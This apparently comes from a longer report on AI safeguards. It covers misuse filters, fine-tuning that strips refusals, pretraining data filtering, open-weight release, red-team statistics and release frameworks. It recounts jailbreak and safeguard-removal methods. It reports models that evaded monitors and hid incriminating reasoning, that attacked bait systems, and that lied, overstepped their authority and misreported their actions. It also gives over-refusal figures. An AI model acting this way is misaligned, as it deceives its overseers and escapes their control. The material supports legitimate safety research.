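To address the privacy objection, Anthropic stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, an approach it says it developed with more than 100 customers. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in late November that the system had reached public beta.

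This arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a thief using an employee's login. It is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model, because the people who review the flags then work for the attacker, and the provider has to rely on its automated checks. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retaining their logs. It evidently judged that it could do without those logs for a few months, which weakens the argument that it needed every customer's logs in June.

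### Staff, computing and delay

Computing is probably no longer the main expense for a large developer, since Anthropic's cascade adds only around 1% to the cost of an answer. Staff are harder to find, and in the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving them from other teams. It later set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Rewriting the biology policy took several weeks and required advice from internal and external experts.

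Other designs need far more computation. The voting method in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack queries the model four times for each prompt, and the 8-billion-parameter guard model is larger than the 7-billion-parameter model it protects.

Running input checks one after another makes the customer wait for all of them, while running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest check. A probe adds almost no delay. The voting method has to collect several answers before it can show the customer anything, and a flag that needs human review may not be handled until the next morning.

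Small developers face different burdens. The pharmacy that rents a closed model gets the provider's filters without building them, but it also gets their mistakes and usually can't adjust the thresholds. If it runs an open-weight model instead, it can download a free classifier, but someone still has to write the policy, choose the threshold and test the result.

Human review, on the other hand, would cost little at that scale, but it might miss a real attack. With 10,000 messages a day and the same error rate as the hypothetical service, the pharmacy would get five false alarms a day. If one message in a million were malicious, a real attack would arrive about every 100 days. The pharmacist would dismiss about 500 false alarms for each real attack, and would probably have stopped reading the alerts carefully long before the first attack came. For a small business, limiting what the assistant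 can do is often a better use of money than adding more alerts.

### Would better training be cheaper?

Developers could avoid many of these burdens if the model itself handled harmful requests well. They would pay for the training once, and the model could use the whole conversation to decide how to respond. They wouldn't have to run a second network on each request or review a queue of flags.

But training produces false refusals too. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs 500 harmful prompts, written by experts to get past safeguards, with 500 harmless prompts on similar topics. Its risk score is the average share of harmful checklist items that a model's answers fulfill. These results are from September 2025, and all the models are now old.

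| Model | Risk score (lower is safer) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 18.1 | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

The middle rows show that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed, though the first and last rows alone suggest a simple one. OpenAI's o3 was nearly as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused about a third as many harmless prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures. This supports the case for spending more on training, but the models differ in much besides their safety training, and filters in the companies' services may have affected some of the scores.

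Leaving out the extra layers saves less than it first appears, because developers replace their models so often. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5. Safety training has to be repeated, or at least rechecked, for each new set of weights, whereas Anthropic used its improved biology safeguards on both models. It had also corrected the original policy in August without retraining Fable 5.

Training is probably the less burdensome way to handle requests that no customer should have answered, and it leaves fewer of them for filters to catch. It is poorly suited to controlling access to virology help, because Anthropic wants to help a vetted scientist but redirect a stranger who asks the same question. If the model were trained to refuse such questions, the company would have to train and maintain a second model for the scientists or accept that the model would refuse them too.

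## What remains when a model is fine-tuned again or its weights are released?

Models are often trained further after safety training. Developers sell services that let customers train a model on their own data, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. How much protection remains depends on who does the extra training and who runs the retrained model.

Suppose the pharmacy wants its assistant to sound more like its own staff. It could upload old customer chats to the developer's fine-tuning service, which would train a separate copy of the model and run it on the developer's servers. Or it could download an open-weight model and host it itself. An attacker could download the same model and run it on a private computer, where nobody else sees the requests.

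| Safeguard | Customer fine-tunes through the developer's service | Company hosts an open-weight model | Attacker runs the weights privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain, but may weaken | Remain, unless the company's own training weakens them | The attacker can remove them |
| Filters and account monitoring | The developer can keep its own running | The company has to add its own | None |
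| Login checks and tool permissions | The customer's | The company's | None on the attacker's machine |
| Dangerous knowledge the model never learned | Still missing | Still missing | Missing until the attacker supplies it |
| Patches and withdrawal | The developer can do both | The company can update its own copy | Neither reaches the attacker |

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

A fine-tuning service typically minimizes the same loss as supervised safety training, the average of −log π(y | x), but over the customer's examples. If none of those examples contains a harmful request, the loss doesn't depend on whether the model would still refuse one, so it doesn't penalize weight changes that weaken refusals.

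One likely reason refusals can disappear after further fine-tuning is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and a collection of ordinary instructions contains thousands of answers that start helping right away. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations. Safety may depend on a small fraction of the weights, or further training may pull the model back toward its behavior after pretraining, which used much more data.

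Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then sent them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After training on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, the share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples instead, costing under 20 cents, raised its share to almost 90%.

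Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did no better. Screening customers' data could catch openly harmful examples, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 that the researchers showed it. But GPT-4 and the other screening tools failed to flag a different set of examples that contained no harmful content yet weakened safety nearly as much.

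*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on this work (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile similar to an open model's. That is reasonable for the trained refusals but too strong for the whole product, because the developer still runs the customer's version and can filter its answers and close the account. The brief lists output filtering among the possible defenses.

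### Whether the model still recognizes harm

A model that refuses less after fine-tuning may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested these explanations on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of those versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

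At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other versions. The models' activations still carried the information that a request was harmful, but this information seemed to have less influence on how the answer started. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, because a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

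This helps a developer that runs its customers' versions, since a probe that reads the request should keep working after harmless fine-tuning. The probes were less accurate on requests from sources absent from their training data, even in the original models. On these requests, they kept a median of 84% of their separation in the weakened versions.

Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, while training on math problems and medical exam questions mostly left them unchanged. The exception was OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points after training on grade-school math. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points. The pharmacy therefore has to test the version it will use, rather than rely on its data being harmless or on a test of an earlier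 version.

### Measuring the change fairly

That test can easily mislead. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless datasets and sent them 1,840 unsafe requests. After math training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which made it seem much safer. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the share was 48.7%, which made it seem much more dangerous. But the model was now answering many requests with a single letter, and the safeguard classifier grading the answers marked many of these as unsafe.

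The choice of test questions could also reverse the conclusion. After math training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend fine-tuning toward a definite goal, such as accuracy on the customer's task, and checking that the answers make sense before grading their safety. They also found that harmfulness often rose early in training and fell later, so testing a model partway through training may overstate the harmfulness of the version a company would deploy.

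Cao and colleagues' graders had a separate label for incoherent text, so nonsense answers probably don't explain the results. But the training runs were short, and some of the weakened models might have recovered with more training.

Methods that try to preserve safety during fine-tuning have mixed results. SafeLoRA reduced the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and kept nearly all of the model's improvement in math. On a science dataset, it made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less accurate and less safe.

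Repairing a damaged model is also uncertain. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four open-weight models and found that the method that did the most damage was not the best at restoring safety. Direct preference optimization generally restored the most, but it noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability. Google's Gemma 2 resisted most attempts to damage it, yet some kinds of extra safety training then made it less safe. If a company downloads a modified model from a stranger, another round of safety training may not fix it.

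Researchers studying deliberate tampering have used such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

### Why lost refusals matter more in a stronger model

Removing the refusals from a model that knows little biology gives an attacker little. FAR.AI, the group behind the AI Security Leaderboard, has tried to measure how the danger grows with knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

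accuracy × compliance

where accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related science that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to help with. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. Removal barely changed accuracy, so the gap is roughly

accuracy × (compliance after − compliance before)

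The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from about 55% to 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified models complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both ends of the size range, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest.

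With safeguards on, the estimate was close to zero for nearly all the models, so it stayed roughly constant as they grew. A developer that tested only the finished chat model would have seen no increase in danger, even though the larger models would have been much more useful to an attacker who removed the refusals.

The product is a crude measure. The accuracy questions are harmless, so a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone through a dangerous project. Random guessing would also get a quarter of them right, which makes the smallest model look more knowledgeable than it is. Correcting for guessing would, if anything, make the gap grow faster with model size. The other main limitation is that fine-tuning away the refusals often lowered scores on ordinary questions by 10 to 30 points, although larger models lost less and another removal method avoided the loss.

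### Scale AI's comparison on cyberattacks

Even when nobody has tampered with them, open-weight models can refuse much less than closed ones. In September 2026, Scale AI sent six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks. The requests covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

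A language model graded the answers. It counted an answer as a violation if it was more useful for attack than for defense and specific enough to act on. This is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, but it doesn't show whether any of the code would have worked.

When Scale AI red-teams models for clients, it also grades severity with two separate scores. Graders first judge the request from the prompt alone, because seeing the answer would bias them. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to doing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply, such as the code if the answer was only an explanation, or just a target if it was a working program. A working scanner for security flaws is therefore a medium-level problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as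 a whole, so they treat three harmless-looking pieces that combine into a tool as the tool itself.

The 44% is the highest rate among the six models, so it isn't an estimate for open-weight models in general. As in Artificial Analysis' index, some of the gap may come from filters in the closed models' services. The test used only single messages, so an attacker who retrained the open-weight model or kept the conversation going would probably get more from it.

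Oathout and colleagues also argue that if a closed model refuses to explain a port scan, a routine check of which entry points on a network are open, the honest developer loses help and the attacker switches to a more permissive model. This argument is strong for basic questions but weaker for work that only the most capable closed models can do, because the attacker can't get equally good help elsewhere.

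### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer could instead limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the pretraining data to remove biology that might help with weapons.

Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. Any document with at least two of them went to a small classifier, which determined whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining data.

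O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. They found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on it, which is another reason to doubt the 55% that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for the smallest Llama model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices together. On the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no measurable loss.

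The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid the main rival defense, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material.

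Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. An attacker who has the right paper can read it without a model, so this failure matters most when the papers are easy to find but hard to understand.

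Ten thousand steps is also not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Each of these runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone equipped to do that could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, since the harmless substitute they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000. They tested small models that were not chat assistants, and used only multiple-choice questions, so it is still uncertain how well a leading model would resist.

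Encouragingly, later work found that filtering works better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using ordinary medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, their largest model needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that one team found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, perhaps because of how OpenAI carried it out.

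Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It works poorly against tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Cybersecurity is probably a hard case, because the knowledge attackers need is hard to separate from what defenders and ordinary programmers need. Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users, and the developer of an open-weight model can't restore it for trusted users alone. The developer of a closed model could do so by connecting vetted scientists' accounts to a database of the missing material.

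### The case for releasing weights anyway

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefits of open release. Outside researchers can inspect the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, and a community can adapt the model to its language if large companies neglect it. Defenders can run the model during an emergency without asking a provider's permission, as Hugging Face did in July. The framework comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has an interest in how open release is judged. However, the framework also describes the risks openly.

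A responsible host can rebuild most of the protection that a closed product has. If the pharmacy runs an open-weight model, it can add message filters, record limits, approval steps and account monitoring. These controls protect against the theft of a neighbor's prescriptions as well as they would around a closed model. But the pharmacy has to maintain them itself, and a fix from the model's developer helps only if the pharmacy installs it.

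None of this restrains someone who wants to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues say that external safeguards are worth releasing with a model but that users can trivially disable them. People have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

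A developer also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, it restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

Running the largest open-weight models takes expertise and expensive hardware, which stops some attackers. Tse and colleagues accept this but point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. The cost of removing the safeguards then matters much less than the cost of running the model, and an attacker may be able to rent the hardware by the hour.

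### What red teaming can decide before release

A developer can respond to a red team's findings about a closed model by adding a filter the following week, but findings made after an open-weight model is released mostly just warn people of the problem. Red teaming before release can still help the developer decide whether to release the weights, to whom and when, but only if the team tests what an attacker would have.

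Testing a model before releasing its weights means first removing the refusals, then measuring what the model can do, including after further training on dangerous subjects. A high refusal rate on the finished chat model is useful to honest hosts, but it is little evidence of what a hostile user could do. The team should then compare the modified model with what people can already download or use. Withholding the model achieves little if it gives an attacker nothing new. But if it offers much more help with a weapon, better refusal training won't solve the problem, and the developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, restrict access or not release the weights.

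Few developers of open-weight models have reported testing them with the safeguards removed. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests. A year later, Casper and colleagues identified gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gave Z.AI a chance to stop, but a staged release works only if the developer is willing to do so. The framework that cites GLM-5.3 as an example doesn't specify what test results would have kept the weights private.

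Comparing each model with what is already available can let risk build up, because the baseline rises with every release that is slightly more dangerous than the last. Suppose a developer accepts any model that gives attackers at most 5% more help than the best one already released. After ten such releases, attackers could have 63% more help than at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to periodically review the accumulated change as well as the step from one model to the next.

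## How is a model judged ready for release?

A developer uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. If testing finds a serious failure, the model is clearly not ready, at least until the failure is fixed. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because testers may not have tried the attacks that would have worked.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws attacks at random, and a share p of all the possible attacks would work. The chance that n attacks in a row fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can then look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

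(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in 20 would produce no failures.

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of tricks from a space of more than 100 million, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper limit on the share that work is therefore 3/1,000, or 0.3%. For a space of 100 million, the result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though many would be near copies of a few tricks. To lower the limit to 100 working combinations, FAR.AI would have needed 3 million trials without finding a universal jailbreak.

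The formula assumes that the tester samples independently and at random from the whole space, that the model and its filters stay the same throughout, and that the graders recognize every success. FAR.AI's graders missed almost a quarter of the successful answers. If graders recognize only a share d of the working attacks, the limit rises to 3/(n × d), so if they recognized half, there could be up to 600,000 working attacks.

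Attackers choose which combinations to try, and FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 25 times the rate of the random search. Attackers as a group also make more attempts than a tester. If one combination in 1,000 worked, a test with 1,000 random trials would find no jailbreaks 37% of the time, but a hundred people trying 100 random combinations each would find about ten.

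The inference is even weaker for adaptive attackers, because they can search for attacks outside the sampled space, where the 0.3% limit doesn't apply. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI found none in those models using fixed attacks.

### The charge of security theater

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveyed companies' red-teaming exercises and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the teams tested, who did the testing, and what decisions followed. With so much variation, a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model even if a few employees had only tested an early version for an afternoon. The researchers concluded that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater," meaning measures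 that look protective but provide little protection.

Better red-teaming exercises address much of this. FAR.AI stated who its attacker was and what counted as a failure, and published its methods and its graders' error rates. Readers can therefore see how little a clean result proves, which is hard to judge from a statement that testing took place.

Outside testers help because they have less reason to want the model to pass. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors work on site in an environment that OpenAI provides, so they probably see more than a tester with an ordinary account but depend more on the company's cooperation.

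However skilled or independent the team is, it also has to test what customers will get. AISI couldn't do this when it checked OpenAI's repairs to GPT-5.5.

Even a well-designed red-teaming exercise is just for show if its findings can't stop a release. The developer's rules and its response when a model fails determine whether they can.

### From a capability to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best settings and tools available, to find out what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

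The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower studies, such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

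For a model that reaches High, OpenAI lists the plausible ways its release could lead to severe harm and matches each to safeguards. It also decides how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. The company can argue that malicious users won't be able to get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people will have access. These arguments correspond roughly to refusals and filters, account monitoring, and verified access.

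A Safeguards Report then sets out the evidence, the remaining risk and any limitations. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The weak point is the standard that safeguards must meet, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." The criticism is fair, because two careful people could read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether the risk was small enough, and the framework wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

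The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI's standard still depends partly on the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

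In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first threshold for weapons depends on how much expected harm the model would add in reference scenarios, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI can test its threshold by measuring how much the model improves a novice's abilities. Google also has to estimate what people would do with the help, which is harder to measure but closer to what matters. Google's framework also covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and handles it through usage policies and investigations.

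Both companies state conditions under which they would halt a release. METR compared twelve published policies and found such conditions in nine of them, though all twelve included safeguards for deployment.

### The first Critical model

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That uncertainty was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

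If a model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company halted only part of its development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It restarted the large run on August 28.

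On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

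OpenAI had to consider both that someone might misuse Astra and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. To test for the second, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left bait in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

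However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a second line of defense. It still released Astra, noting that the model was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall.

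That may have been the right decision, but an outsider can't check it. The two statements OpenAI published that week include many test results but don't specify what results would have prevented Astra's release.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Later that month, OpenAI did cancel the planned October release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

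*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authority, and the other tested how it reported its actions. The reported problems did not involve jailbreaks. For example, a pharmacist might ask an assistant to move some refills to another branch, and the assistant might also change a dose and report only the moves. A filter for harmful requests would miss this because the request is harmless, but tool permissions could still block the dose change.

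The decision is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is only one case. The company also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it probably lost less by holding back an update than it would have by holding back its first model of that kind.

Several academics welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to find out how the company made them. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

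### Two proposed standards

An outside standard would at least let people compare one company's decision with another's. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no known or easily discoverable version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably get usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues state that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. Failing it is more informative, because it shows that an attacker can use easy, familiar methods that other companies' products already resist.

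*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the GovAI proposal, covers only biology but calls for much broader reporting. For each major way of offering the model, developers would publish how easily people can get past the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. They would also explain how their requirements rise as the model becomes more helpful to an attacker, and how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.

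Outsiders can apply FAR.AI's standard with an ordinary developer account. But a model that refused every question about biology would pass, because the standard counts only successful attacks. The GovAI report calls for a model's false-positive rate on harmless prompts, which would reveal this problem. Much of the information the report calls for is available only to the developer, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation or a legal requirement to get it.

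Neither is a complete test of readiness. FAR.AI has postponed adaptive attacks to a later version of its test. GovAI acknowledges that most evaluations focus on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring. Its method for combining all of these into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker is still preliminary. A regulator could still use FAR.AI's test to reject the weakest products and GovAI's reports to compare the rest.

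### What the law requires

No developer has to follow either proposal. The table separates the legal duties from the voluntary promises.

| Document | Status | On testing | On safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing | They must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
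| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories define measurable risk tiers and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators | Safeguards must be robust to jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, and a release may go ahead only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors | The framework must describe their safeguards and how they review them before deployment |
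| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | They have agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 |

According to the text METR quotes, the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so developers have to describe the next level of danger before they have a model that reaches it. But they choose the tiers themselves and decide what risk is acceptable. Developers that don't sign the Code still have to comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it.

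California's law also sets no passing score and prescribes no particular filter or attack test. It adds a requirement that a large developer comply with its own published framework. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's law. It covers harm starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law, so breaking a promise that appears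 only there would probably not violate the duty to follow the published framework.

The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has less legal force than either. The dates in the table come from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

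Governments also influence releases outside these rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the US government asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. Such a request can take effect much faster than a law, but other developers can't tell from it what they would have to show to avoid a similar request.

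### What reopens the decision

A release decision applies only to the product the developer tested. If the pharmacy approved an assistant that could only answer questions, that approval is out of date once the assistant can also read email and change refills. The Preparedness Framework likewise calls for a new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply after a significant change, such as a major new feature, a fine-tuning service or the release of the weights.

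On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots," always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that runs continuously has more chances to encounter a hidden instruction or exceed its authority than a chat that ends after ten minutes. Testing the chat product therefore can't show whether the agent is safe, even if both use the same weights.

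A new attack can undermine the decision to release a model even if the product hasn't changed. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recording these conditions in advance is useful because bad news is harder to acknowledge after it arrives. For example, a developer could write that its case for release depends on no universal jailbreak being public, and reopen the decision if one appeared.

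An incident can show a developer that it needs safeguards at an earlier stage. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents did the damage because they were running inside the company without those safeguards, and a review only before public release would have come too late. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use models like Astra internally. When its monitors raise the highest-priority alert during training or testing, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

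OpenAI has also said that it needs to extend the Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls safety cases an aspiration and says a framework for them is still in progress.

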